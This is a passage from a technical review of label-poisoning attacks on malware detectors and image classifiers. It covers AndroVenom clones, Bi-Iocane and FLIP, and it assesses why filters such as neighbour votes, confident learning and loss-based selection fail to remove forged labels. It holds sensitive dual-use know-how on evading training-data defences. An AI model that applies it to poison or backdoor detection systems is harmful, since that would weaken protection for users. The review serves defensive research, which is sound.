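| MaMaDroid, random forest | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| MalScan, random forest | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |

Even 1,000 clones failed against the linear SVM at an FPR of 0.1%, although five always succeeded at 1%. This is probably because a linear SVM stops adjusting its weights for a training sample once the sample's score is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. The clones can therefore push TikTok's score up to that margin but hardly beyond it. If the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is above the margin, more clones won't help.

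None of this shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the boosted trees' true positive rate stayed between 96.4% and 96.6% regardless of the number of clones, and the other classifiers' rates changed by about one percentage point or less.

### The neighbour vote against the bulk attack

Lan and colleagues ran Deep k-NN with k set to 3 and 11 on training data with 10% forged labels.

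The vote helped the linear SVM and the neural network but harmed the other classifiers. Lan and colleagues report that, with k = 11 and an FPR of 0.1%, it raised the neural network's TPR by 20% and lowered the boosted trees' by 20%. They presumably mean percentage points, since a relative increase of 20% would add only about one point to the network's 6.2%. The network would then detect about 26% of malware, less than half of what it detected before the attack, and the boosted trees would fall from about 77% to 57%. Lan and colleagues give the other results only as curves, which show a clear loss for both random forests.

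The gain for the linear SVM agrees with Paudice and colleagues' finding that their relabelling method repaired linear classifiers. They did not test other kinds of classifier, so they could not have found the problems with boosted trees or random forests.

Most of the harm to the boosted trees comes from the filter itself. On clean data, the same setting lowered their TPR from 88.2% to 72.6%. The vote may well have deleted most of the forged samples too, as one would expect when they are scattered among benign apps. Lan and colleagues did not count how many it deleted, so their results don't show whether the filter missed the forged labels or found them and removed too many other samples.

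### The neighbour vote against 100 clones

Lan and colleagues always used 100 clones for the targeted attack. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: without a filter, with k = 3 and with k = 11. The ASR columns are for the poisoned training set and the TPR columns for the clean one.

| Features and classifier | ASR at 1% FPR | ASR at 0.1% FPR | Clean TPR at 1% FPR | Clean TPR at 0.1% FPR |
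|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 100 / 100 / 90 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 92.5 / 92.3 / 89.1 | 57.0 / 62.9 / 60.8 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 30 / 0 | 96.6 / 95.6 / 93.3 | 88.2 / 85.3 / 72.6 |
| Drebin, neural network | 70 / 100 / 100 | 30 / 60 / 80 | 90.4 / 91.0 / 90.1 | 51.9 / 58.8 / 57.0 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 / 0 | 85.4 / 81.1 / 70.1 | 58.9 / 35.3 / 12.1 |
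| MalScan, random forest | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88.6 / 85.1 / 78.6 | 66.8 / 18.5 / 14.3 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter did almost nothing to stop the attack, which still succeeded on at least nine of the ten splits with every classifier.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the filter seems to stop the attack on the boosted trees and both random forests, at least with k = 11, but this is probably because the threshold changes. When filtering makes some benign apps score higher, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the FPR at 0.1%. TikTok can then avoid an alarm even if its score is as high as before, and so can a lot of malware. The ASR reached zero only where the TPR had also dropped sharply.

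The results at an FPR of 1% support this reading. With the filter on, none of the classifiers ever flagged TikTok when there were no clones, but the boosted trees and both random forests flagged it on every split when there were 100. Enough clones must therefore have survived the vote to keep TikTok's score above those of about 99% of benign apps. The filter had not undone the attack, and an operator who later lowered the threshold to catch more malware would flag TikTok again.

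The filter appeared to help the attacker with the neural network, where the attack success rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from three out of ten to eight out of ten. This is weak evidence that the filter made matters worse, because a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the filter had no effect, and the network's attack success rate had already ranged from 20% to 60% without any filter.

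### What filtering costs when the data are clean

Most training sets probably contain few or no forged labels, so a defender who filters routinely will usually be filtering clean data. With MalScan's features and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the random forest detected 668 of every 1,000 malicious apps before filtering and 185 after filtering with k = 3. With MaMaDroid's features and k = 11, detections fell from 589 to 121 per 1,000.

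Those losses are larger than any the bulk attack caused in the same classifiers. Forging 20% of the labels lowered the MalScan classifier's TPR by about 12 points at this FPR, whereas filtering clean data with k = 3 lowered it by 48. MaMaDroid's TPR fell by 19 points under the attack, but by 24 when the data was filtered with k = 3 and by 47 with k = 11. Even for the boosted trees, filtering with k = 11 lowered TPR by about 16 points, slightly more than the worst bulk attack did. For all three classifiers, accepting the forged labels would have been better than running the vote with k = 11.

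At an FPR of 1%, filtering lowered the TPR less. The vote with k = 3 lowered it by one point for the boosted trees and by about four for the random forests. With k = 11, these models lost roughly 3, 10 and 15 points. The linear SVM and the neural network lost little at either setting. Their higher TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% are within the variation between splits, so they don't show that filtering improves these models.

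Lan and colleagues suggest that filtering shifts the distribution of the training data and that tree-based models perform badly under such a shift. A more specific explanation would fit the pattern of losses. A neighbour vote deletes benign apps that resemble malware, and a model needs these examples to learn not to flag similar apps. Without them, a flexible model that would have learned many such exceptions would give high scores to a few harmless apps. Only about four false alarms are allowed at an FPR of 0.1%, so a few such apps are enough to raise the threshold and lower the TPR. The linear SVM can't learn isolated exceptions well, so the deletions would affect it less. The vote also deletes malware that resembles ordinary software, which would lower the TPR at either setting.

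Nobody has checked this explanation. Lan and colleagues could test it by listing the deleted samples and comparing them with the benign apps that the filtered model scores highest.

### Does closeness between clones explain the failure?

Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to clones whose shared false labels make one another look correct. This explanation is very likely right for the targeted attack, because 100 clones can easily fill a neighbourhood of 11.

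The explanation Lan and colleagues offer after discussing both attacks doesn't fit the bulk attack, because its forged samples are scattered at random and rarely outnumber the correctly labelled apps around them. It also can't explain the losses on clean data, which has no clones or forged labels. In the bulk test, the vote's main problem seems to be that it deletes genuine samples.

### What the AndroVenom test leaves out

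Lan and colleagues tested one detector and no k above 15. That limit favours the attacker, because the rule of Peri and colleagues requires a far larger k against 100 clones. Within that range, Lan and colleagues reported the values of k that worked best against the attack on TikTok, which favours the defence, because a real defender wouldn't know which app was under attack and so couldn't choose k this way.

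They tested the filter only against 100 clones, although five were enough for most of their attacks. The vote would have been much more likely to remove five, and that result would have been more useful to defenders, because an attacker has little reason to upload 100 files if five will do. They also tested the filter against the bulk attack at only one level of poisoning.

The only target was TikTok, a very large and popular app whose clones may have fewer unrelated apps nearby than those of a simple torch or calculator app would. The ten splits varied the training data but not the target, so the ASR of 100% does not show that the attack would work on every benign app.

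The MaMaDroid figures are less reliable than those for Drebin because the clones existed only as feature vectors, and no app could produce the MaMaDroid vectors. The lack of a count of deleted samples matters more, because that count would have shown directly whether the vote kept the clones, whether it removed the scattered forgeries and how much genuine malware it deleted.

### Six defences against Bi-Iocane

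Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of defences and used real files as their forged samples. They used the same 60 target programs and eight Windows detectors as in their main experiment, with 100 forged samples for each target. The labels came from Microsoft Defender alone in one set of tests and from 13 engines combined in the other.

Before applying any defence, the researchers measured how the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of forged samples. The table gives the average ASR across the eight detectors.

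| Forged samples per target | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The detectors' general performance hardly changed. Yang and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The average F1 score was 97.43% without poison and never below 97.28% with it, so a routine validation test would probably have missed this attack as well. However, F1 does not measure performance at a very low FPR, where the AndroVenom experiments found the most damage.

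Five of the six defences were filters. Yang and colleagues applied each in the detector's own feature space, deleted the 5% of samples in each class that looked most suspicious, and retrained the detector. Two of the filters were spectral signatures and a combination of centroid distance and the slab test, called sphere and slab filtering. The other three work differently:

- Beatrix compares how strongly pairs of a network's internal values occur together.
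- Loss-based filtering looks for samples that the model fits unusually well or badly during training.
- SCAn tests whether one class looks like a mixture of two populations.

The sixth defence, deep partition aggregation (DPA), keeps all the training data. It divides the data into five separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote.

The table gives the average ASR that Yang and colleagues report after each defence. The last column gives the largest fall for any single detector with labels from 13 engines.

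| Defence | ASR, Microsoft Defender | ASR, 13 engines | Largest fall for one detector, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.92% | 92.08% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 93.13% | 86.67% | 15 (MalConv) |
| Sphere and slab filtering | 90.42% | 86.19% | 18 (MalConv) |
| Beatrix | 88.75% | 83.10% | 18 (MalConv) |
| Loss-based filtering | 88.54% | 82.14% | 45 (IMCFN) |
| SCAn | 92.50% | 84.29% | 23 (MalGraph) |
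| DPA | 88.88% | 86.38% | 16 (MalGraph) |

The strongest defence, loss-based filtering, lowered the average attack success rate from 92.08% to 82.14%, so the attack still worked on about four out of five targets. The printed averages are slightly wrong. Recalculating them from the eight detectors' figures in each row gives values up to 1.9 points higher or 1.2 points lower, and the correct average for loss-based filtering is 82.92%. These errors don't affect the conclusion.

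More than half of this best result comes from one detector, IMCFN, which converts programs to images and whose ASR fell from 100% to 55%. The ASR for the other seven detectors fell by an average of only four points, and two of them became slightly more vulnerable. With labels from Microsoft Defender, the same filter lowered IMCFN's ASR only to 88%, so the large fall may not be repeatable. With labels from 13 engines, the ASR rose in seven of the 48 combinations of six defences and eight detectors.

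Yang and colleagues do not report how many forged samples any filter removed, but a filter could have removed all of them. Each class had about 84,000 genuine training samples and 3,000 forged ones, so deleting 5% of a class removed about 4,400 samples. A filter that ranked every forged sample as more anomalous than every genuine one would have removed all the forged samples and about 1,400 genuine ones per class. Random deletion would have removed about five of the 100 forged samples for each target.

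The attack's success without a defence roughly indicates where the filters fell between these extremes. The ASR of 82.14% after loss-based filtering is about what 25 to 50 forged samples per target achieve without a filter. The filter could therefore have removed half or even three quarters of the poison and still have left a working attack. It could also have removed much less, and the ASR could have fallen for another reason, such as random variation between training runs. Even deleting 90 of the 100 forged samples would leave ten, which were enough for an ASR of 70%. A filter can therefore score very well on the usual measure, the share of poison it catches, and still fail to stop a targeted attack.

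Yang and colleagues say the defences fail because they rely on poisoned samples looking abnormal, whereas Bi-Iocane's are valid files close to normal ones. This is a good explanation for detectors that use only the features, but it is less convincing for filters that examine each class separately. Those filters compare a benign program that has a forged malware label with malware, not with the benign programs it may resemble.

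The attack's design also made the forged samples hard to detect. Each class contained forged samples for 30 unrelated programs, and the 100 versions of each program made up little more than 0.1% of the class. Spectral signatures look for one dominant direction and SCAn looks for one additional population, but the forged samples formed 30 small clusters in different places. Both methods, like Beatrix, come from research on backdoors, in which all the poisoned samples share a trigger.

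Loss-based filtering may also have targeted samples with a low loss when it should have targeted those with a high loss. Yang and colleagues cite anti-backdoor learning, a method designed for backdoored images. A network learns these images unusually quickly, so the method singles out samples with a low loss. A sample whose label contradicts its features should be hard to learn, at least at first, and have a high loss. Yang and colleagues do not specify which samples they deleted.

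DPA was very unlikely to work with these settings. Each file goes into only one of the five parts, so two poisoned files can change at most two of the five votes, which is too few to overturn a unanimous correct verdict. Three files could be enough. With 100 forged samples per target, each part receives about 20. DPA with hundreds of parts would tolerate more forged samples, but each model would have less training data.

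Like Lan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues tested the defences at only one level of poisoning, in their case the highest. They did not report the detectors' F1 scores or false alarms after filtering, so we don't know how much the defences worsened the detectors' performance. They also combined benign and malicious targets in one ASR, although the benign programs needed larger alterations and might have been easier to filter out. They did not try a neighbour vote, but with 100 similar files per target, a small k would probably have failed for the same reason it did with AndroVenom.

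### The claim about anomaly detectors in general

Lan and colleagues say in their abstract that attackers can flip decisions about chosen apps "while evading anomaly detectors operating on the training data". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that 100 clones of TikTok get past a neighbour vote with a small k. Yang and colleagues' results make the broader claim more plausible for targeted attacks, because five quite different filters also left most of the attack intact. Neither study supports the broader claim for bulk attacks, because Yang and colleagues did not run one and Lan and colleagues did not measure whether the vote found the forged samples.

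Tests on other kinds of poisoning also suggest that a result for one detector and one kind of poison is weak evidence about other combinations. In experiments by Utomo and colleagues, an isolation forest caught anywhere from none to all of the backdoored Windows samples, depending on the values in the trigger.

A filter can also do well if it learns from data that the attacker has not touched. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested such a filter against malware falsely labelled as benign. They disguised working Windows malware by adding imported functions and sections taken from benign programs. Their filter had three classifiers trained on a separate dataset, which used byte statistics, strings and libraries, and file structure respectively. A new sample entered the training set only if all three agreed about it.

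The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, but it let through only 84.5% of the clean data. The structural classifier stopped 94.2% of that malware by itself, while the other two stopped 25.0% and 18.4%, so the result depended almost entirely on one kind of feature. Dolejš and colleagues used a reduced set of 12,500 files and did not test labels forged through antivirus engines.

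Their approach might still suit forged labels well. Yang and colleagues chose only targets that all their detectors classified correctly before the attack, and they argue that Bi-Iocane barely changes a program's features. If so, a detector trained on clean data should also classify most of the forged samples correctly, and its verdict would contradict the forged label. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, none of the classifiers flagged TikTok before the clones arrived, so the same check should expose many of the clones. The check requires a training set known to be free of forged labels, which a builder who takes all labels from VirusTotal does not have.

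## Methods built for accidental label errors

The filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested needs training data that no attacker has touched. Methods for cleaning up accidental label errors usually don't need it, because they identify suspect labels from the faulty dataset itself. Lan and colleagues mention that such methods can suppress flipped labels during training, but the only one they tried was Deep k-NN.

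### How antivirus labels go wrong by accident

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal rescanned every day for over a year. They recorded about 2.6 million changes of verdict across 65 engines. Two thirds of the changes followed an update to the engine, but 15% came from engines that had not changed. More than half of all the changes were brief glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and soon changed it back.

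Combining the engines' verdicts hides most of these label changes. The table shows how many files would have changed label at least once during the year, depending on how many engines had to flag a file before it counted as malicious.

| Engines required | Files whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

For any threshold from 2 to 31, the share stayed below 10%. Yet of the 93 earlier papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's verdicts, 50 counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it.

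A stable label can still be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues checked accuracy on a few hundred files of known status, thresholds between 2 and 15 worked well, but only if the benign files were not obfuscated. Obfuscation scrambles a program's code to make it hard to analyse, and some engines raised many false alarms on obfuscated software. Groups of engines also gave nearly identical verdicts.

Later work on Android apps supports this. *Maat* (2020) found that labelling recent apps malicious when at least three or four antivirus engines flagged them was more accurate than requiring only one engine or half of them, but the accuracy of such rules shifted within four months. In *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset covering many years of Android malware, stricter thresholds exclude a substantial share of apps that may be malicious. Meng and colleagues found that removing or replacing an app's digital signature,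 without changing its code, lowered its detections by 24% to 31%.

Family names are even less reliable. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic labels for 8,172 malware samples with the names in experts' published analyses. AVClass2, a newer version of the tool Lan and colleagues used, contradicted the experts on 42.5% of the samples it named, and another tool, ClarAVy, did so on 37.1%. Both tools gave the same wrong family name to 25.4% of the samples they both named.

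These precautions against accidental errors do little against forged labels. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes another large Android dataset, notes that researchers commonly treat the number of detections as a measure of confidence in the label. AndroVenom's altered apps had about 13 detections each, which Lan and colleagues point out is in the range where Zhu and colleagues found labels to be stable. The samples of RelayNFC, a genuine malware family in Bai and colleagues' collection, had between 12 and 14 detections, so any threshold that keeps all of them also keeps the typical forged app.

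Vendors might withdraw the false verdicts after a few weeks. Lan and colleagues had VirusTotal delete their 160 altered apps, so their experiment doesn't show how long the verdicts would have lasted.

### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how often samples of each true class receive each label, and then removes the samples that look mislabelled. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

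1. Divide the training data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to predict the fifth. Repeat this until every sample has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class j, calculate a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of class j among the samples labelled j.
3. Count a sample as probably belonging to class j if its predicted probability of j is at least t_j. If more than one class qualifies, choose the most probable.
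4. Tabulate the given labels against these probable classes, and scale each row up to the number of samples with that label. The result estimates how many labels of each kind are false.
5. Remove the samples whose label and probable class differ, and train the final model on the rest.

The thresholds account for a model whose confidence is generally lower for one class than for the other. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 apps are labelled malware and 1,000 are labelled benign.

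| Label | Probably malware | Probably benign | Unclear | Estimated false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 780 | 180 | 40 | 188 |
| Benign | 10 | 940 | 50 | 11 |

About 19% of the malware labels seem to be false, compared with 1% of the benign ones. A builder who saw this imbalance would have reason to suspect forgery, because AndroVenom produces errors in only one direction.

MalWhiteout adapts this approach to Android malware. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* that it combines confident learning with an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several models so that the estimate depends less on any one model's mistakes.

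### Selecting samples by their loss

A model's loss on a sample measures how badly its prediction fits the label. The usual formula is

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the given label)

If an app is labelled malware, the loss is about 0.05 when the model gives it a 95% chance of being malware and about 3 when the model gives it a 5% chance. Correct labels tend to reinforce one another during training, so the model fits them early. An isolated wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar samples, so its loss stays high until the model memorises it. Loss-based selection therefore trains a model briefly and sets aside the samples with the highest loss.

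Zhang and colleagues describe Differential Training as a method that calculates a sample's loss on differently processed versions of the dataset, then applies anomaly detection to these values to find and correct false labels. Because the detector flags samples that a model learns in an unusual way, it can expose a false label even when the sample's features are ordinary.

### RoMaC

Zhang and colleagues' method, RoMaC, deals with false labels and unequal class sizes together. It sorts malware into families, some of which are over a hundred times larger than others. Families with few samples are hard for a model to learn, so their samples have a high loss even when the labels are correct.

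RoMaC first trains a network on all the labels and keeps a running average of each sample's loss, because the loss at any one moment fluctuates:

new average = γ × current loss + (1 − γ) × old average

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old values fade. RoMaC then removes the labels from the 10% of samples with the highest average, but keeps the samples themselves.

Next, RoMaC uses the network to predict new labels for these samples. It makes a slightly altered copy of each sample by replacing some feature values with values from other samples. If the network assigns the copy to a family with at least 95% confidence, the network learns to give a more heavily altered copy the same label. For small families, these new labels count only a tenth as much, because they are often wrong. Finally, RoMaC trains six such models with different weights for small families and averages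 their predictions.

Zhang and colleagues used test data of 11,455 malware samples from 74 families. To create false labels, they obfuscated 30% to 70% of the samples, which often makes antivirus engines name the wrong family. They estimate that this made 20% to 50% of the labels wrong. The table gives results for a network that uses patterns of processor instructions as features. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over families, so small families count as much as large ones.

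| Obfuscated samples | Macro-F1, ordinary network | Macro-F1, RoMaC | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, RoMaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.658 | 0.794 | 78.3% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 0.645 | 0.803 | 77.2% | 87.1% |
| 70% | 0.442 | 0.528 | 61.5% | 72.1% |

RoMaC clearly helps, but much of the gain is unrelated to obfuscation and probably comes from better treatment of small families. Its macro-F1 lead over the ordinary network was 0.136 without obfuscation and only 0.086 at the highest level. The lead was also larger without obfuscation for all five sets of features that Zhang and colleagues tried, including Drebin's and MalScan's.

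The "clean" labels are also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues took them from AVClass, which needed only two antivirus engines to give the same name. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that many such names are wrong, so RoMaC may partly have learned to reproduce the engines' mistakes.

None of these tests involved an attacker. Obfuscation affected the labels because of weaknesses in the engines, and nobody chose samples to mislead the model. Researchers have tried confident learning against backdoors planted by changing only labels. Yang and colleagues tried a loss-based filter against Bi-Iocane, and it left most of the attack intact.

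### Where the errors fall

These methods work best when errors are scattered, or at least when the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Confident learning states this as an explicit assumption. If y is the true class, ỹ the given label and x the features, then

P(ỹ | y, x) = P(ỹ | y)

In other words, an unusual benign app is no more likely to be mislabelled than a typical one. Loss-based selection doesn't need this equation, but it does need correct labels to outnumber false ones among similar samples. Otherwise, the model would learn the false labels first.

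Scattered errors do little damage when there are many classes. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, randomly changed the labels of Windows malware from seven families. An SVM's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, although a random forest's accuracy fell steadily. If 60% of a family's labels are spread evenly over the six other families, the correct label is still the most common, with 40% of the samples against 10% for each wrong label.

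That result shouldn't reassure anyone who trains a classifier to separate malware from benign software. With two classes, every false label on a benign app is "malware". Lan and colleagues' linear SVM detected far less malware under their bulk attack. Bhargava and Stamp call their random flips an attack, but choosing labels at random gives up most of an attacker's advantage.

Bai and colleagues measured how much the pattern of label errors affects a classifier's accuracy. They took samples that Kaspersky's engine had named, and found that it contradicted the experts on more than half of them. They then replaced the experts' names with wrong ones at the same rate. When they picked the wrong names at random, the accuracy of a family classifier called AndMFC fell from 96.8% to 81.4%. When the wrong names followed Kaspersky's usual confusions, it fell to 54.2%. With Kaspersky's actual labels,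 it was 44.5%. Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in naming, but their simulation also ignored which samples within a family the engine got wrong.

According to *LAMDA*, label errors that depend on a sample's features do more harm than errors that are uniform or depend only on class, and even a few can substantially lower the accuracy of a model that sorts Android malware into families. Clones are an extreme case of feature-dependent error. With 100 TikTok clones in Lan and colleagues' training set, only about 0.6% of the benign apps have a false label, but nearly every label close to TikTok in feature space is false.

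### How clones get past these methods

Confident learning tests each sample with a model that was not trained on it, to avoid circular reasoning. This precaution fails with clones because the model was trained on other clones. If a builder randomly divides the data into five parts, the prediction for each of 100 clones comes from a model trained on about 79 of the others. Even with only ten clones, the model is trained on about seven of the others.

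Lan and colleagues' targeted attack shows what such a model would predict for a held-out clone, because the genuine TikTok app was also an unseen program close to the clones in the training set. Five clones were enough for most of the classifiers to give TikTok a higher malware score than about 99% of benign apps. If a held-out clone scored similarly, its predicted probability of being benign would almost certainly be below the threshold t_benign, the average for apps labelled benign, so confident learning would leave its malware label unchanged.

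A builder could prevent this by putting near-identical apps in the same part, so that the model testing a clone had seen none of the others. The clones would probably look benign, since none of the classifiers flagged TikTok without them. But the same rule would hold back entire malware families, and a family that resembles ordinary software more than it resembles other malware would also look mislabelled, as it does in a neighbour vote with a large k.

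Loss-based selection has a similar problem, because the loss falls for all the clones once the model fits the group. A running average only delays this. Suppose the clones' running average is 3 when the model learns to fit them and their loss drops to 0.05. With γ = 0.1, the average falls to about 0.4 after 20 more updates, and the clones may no longer be among the worst 10%.

Five clones influence the model less than 100 do, so their loss may stay high for longer, and a builder who measures the loss early has a better chance of catching a small group. The right moment is hard to choose, because the model must have learned the genuine patterns but not yet the false ones. RoMaC's relabelling depends on the same timing. If the network already classes the clones as malware when RoMaC removes their labels, it will confidently assign them the same labels again.

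### Where the methods should still work

A random bulk attack fits the assumption behind confident learning almost perfectly. Every benign app is equally likely to be labelled as malware, whatever its features, and no malware is labelled as benign. Ideally, confident learning would estimate the number of forged malware labels correctly and find no errors among the benign labels.

The model that makes the predictions must first withstand the forged labels. Boosted trees look like the better choice because they withstood Lan and colleagues' bulk attack far better than the neural network did. Loss-based selection usually needs a network, and a builder would have to stop training it before it memorised the false labels.

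Choosing how many samples to remove is also difficult. RoMaC's setting of 10% would be just enough to cover the 3,287 forged samples in Lan and colleagues' filter test, and only if they all ranked above every genuine one. Raising the limit is risky. With 40% of the samples obfuscated, removing the labels from half the data instead of a tenth lowered RoMaC's macro-F1 from 0.698 to 0.433. Confident learning has the advantage of estimating the number from the data.

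An attacker who forged labels only for benign apps that resemble malware would break the assumption, because the errors would then depend on features.

### Five forged samples among 32,878

Even if a detector catches every clone, almost all the apps it flags can be false alarms. Lan and colleagues' training set had 32,878 apps, and five clones were enough for most of their targeted attacks. Suppose a detector finds all five and wrongly flags 1% of the other 32,873 apps. It flags 5 + 329 = 334 apps, of which 1.5% are forged.

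The same detector looks far better against larger attacks:

| Forged samples among 32,878 | Apps flagged | Share of flagged apps that are forged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 334 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 428 | 23% |
| 3,287 | 3,583 | 92% |

With only five clones, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 6,600 genuine apps if half of the flagged apps were to be forged.

Whether 334 apps are too many depends on what happens to them. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, checking them all takes about 56 hours, which a company might accept for an important training set but not for every daily update. Deleting them automatically removes only 1% of the data, but these may be the unusual samples that a classifier most needs, and the neighbour vote showed how much filtering can reduce detection even when the data is clean. The example is also optimistic, since none of the filters tested on forged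 labels has been shown to find every clone while flagging so few apps.

### Rare families and unequal classes

Many of the false alarms would probably be rare malware. In Bai and colleagues' collection, the ten largest of the 187 families account for more than half the samples, while 91 families have fewer than ten samples each. A model has few examples to learn from in these small families, so the loss on a correctly labelled sample can stay high, and confident learning may assign the sample to another class.

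Zhang and colleagues' comparisons show that unequal family sizes can undo the benefit of a method for false labels. When obfuscation had renamed the classes in the code of 40% of the samples, MentorMix, which handles false labels but not unequal family sizes, had a macro-F1 of 0.587, compared with 0.610 for an ordinary network with no protection. RoMaC's extra steps for small families raised its score to 0.706, but they wouldn't carry over directly to a classifier with only two classes. If malware and benign apps are equally numerous, as in Lan and colleagues' data, weighting by class size has no effect, and the small families remain hidden inside the malware class.

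Unequal class sizes also weaken detectors designed for deliberate poisoning. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, planted a backdoor in a set of handwritten digits in which one class was larger than the other nine. They labelled poisoned images from the smaller classes as members of the largest. The table shows the share of poisoned images that three existing detectors caught, followed by the share of clean images they wrongly flagged.

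| Size of the large class relative to the small ones | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 times | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 times | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 times | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

At the most extreme ratio, all three found almost nothing. SCALE-UP's perfect score at a ratio of 100 is hardly better, because it also flagged 84% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues explain that many detectors rely on statistics of whole classes, but large classes dominate these statistics and small classes have too little data to estimate them. The attack also became easier as the imbalance grew.

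Lin and colleagues' own method, also called RPP, tests each sample separately. It briefly trains a model on the suspect data, adds random noise to a sample many times, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change on average. A trigger keeps the prediction close to the attacker's class despite the noise, so RPP flags samples whose predictions change unusually little. It sets the threshold using a separate set of clean samples, which lets them prove a limit on the rate of false alarms. They report that RPP detected poisoned images much more accurately than existing defences, particularly when classes were unequal.

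RPP is unlikely to help against forged antivirus labels. AndroVenom's clones have no trigger, and they form a small cluster labelled as malware that may lie among benign apps. Noise could easily move a clone out of that cluster and change its prediction, in which case RPP would classify the clone as clean. RPP also needs clean data, and its random noise makes little sense for Drebin's features, which are zeros and ones.

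## How the choice of feature space changes detection

The detectors described so far measure distances either in a fixed set of features or in the hidden layers of a network trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam tested how much this choice matters by changing only the features while keeping the detectors, the measures of success and a single attack on image labels the same. They also retrained the attacked model after filtering to see whether finding false labels made the model safer.

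### A backdoor made only of false labels

The attack was FLIP, which Jha, Hayase and Oh introduced in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023). An ordinary backdoor attack adds a trigger to some training images, but FLIP changes only labels. The trigger first appears when the attacker uses it on the finished model. To choose the labels, the attacker works in three steps:

1. Train a model on ordinary backdoored data, such as trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer". Save its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at intervals.
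2. Start from a saved set of parameters θ and take two separate training steps. One uses the backdoored images and leads to θ′. The other uses clean versions of the same images with adjustable labels and leads to φ. Adjust the labels to make this ratio as small as possible:

   ‖θ′ − φ‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

3. Flip the labels of the images for which the adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class.

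If the ratio were zero at every step, training on clean images with false labels would produce exactly the backdoored model. In practice the match is looser, but the backdoor still works. Jha and colleagues flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, and the model then classified 99.8% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Flipping 1,500 labels without this optimisation achieved only 23%.

FLIP, like AndroVenom's bulk attack, falsifies some labels and leaves the features unchanged. When Dey and Islam repeated the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels belonged to images of trucks. These were photographs of different trucks, though, so the experiment is not direct evidence about clones.

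### The same detectors in four spaces

Dey and Islam trained an image classifier, ResNet-32, on the poisoned labels and used its last hidden layer as the first feature space. The second came from the same network trained on correct labels. It served only as a control, since a defender with correct labels wouldn't need a detector. The other two came from a small and a large version of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels. Dey and Islam didn't train DINOv2 any further.

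They compared neighbour tests with what they call prototype audits. The basic neighbour test scores an image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. A prototype audit compares the image with the average of each class:

s(x, y) = (highest similarity of x to any class average) − (similarity of x to the average of class y)

The score is zero if the labelled class fits best, and it rises the better some other class fits. False labels distort the class averages, so in the main version Dey and Islam dropped the 20% of examples in each class farthest from its average and recalculated the average.

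AUROC measures a detector by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned sample a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For dogs relabelled as cats, the neighbour test scored 0.546 on features learned from the poisoned labels, 0.967 on features from the small DINOv2 and 0.995 on features learned from correct labels.

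The network's design can't explain the first result, because the same design gave the best result when the labels were correct. Training on false labels must have spoiled the features. A network that learns to label certain dogs as cats also moves them towards the cats in its hidden layer, where the false label then matches the labels of their neighbours. Jha and colleagues had seen images with flipped labels merge with the target class in this way.

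This affects how to interpret some earlier results. Peri and colleagues' neighbour vote benefited from features learned from clean data, whereas Yang and colleagues ran their filters in each detector's own feature space, which the forged labels may already have distorted if the detector was a neural network.

AUROC gives equal weight to the whole ranking, but a filter deletes only the top-ranked samples. Dey and Islam therefore also report AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of flagged samples that are poisoned as a defender works down the list. Random guessing would score 0.03 here.

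| Feature space | Neighbour test, truck to deer | Neighbour test, dog to cat | Prototype audit, truck to deer | Prototype audit, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
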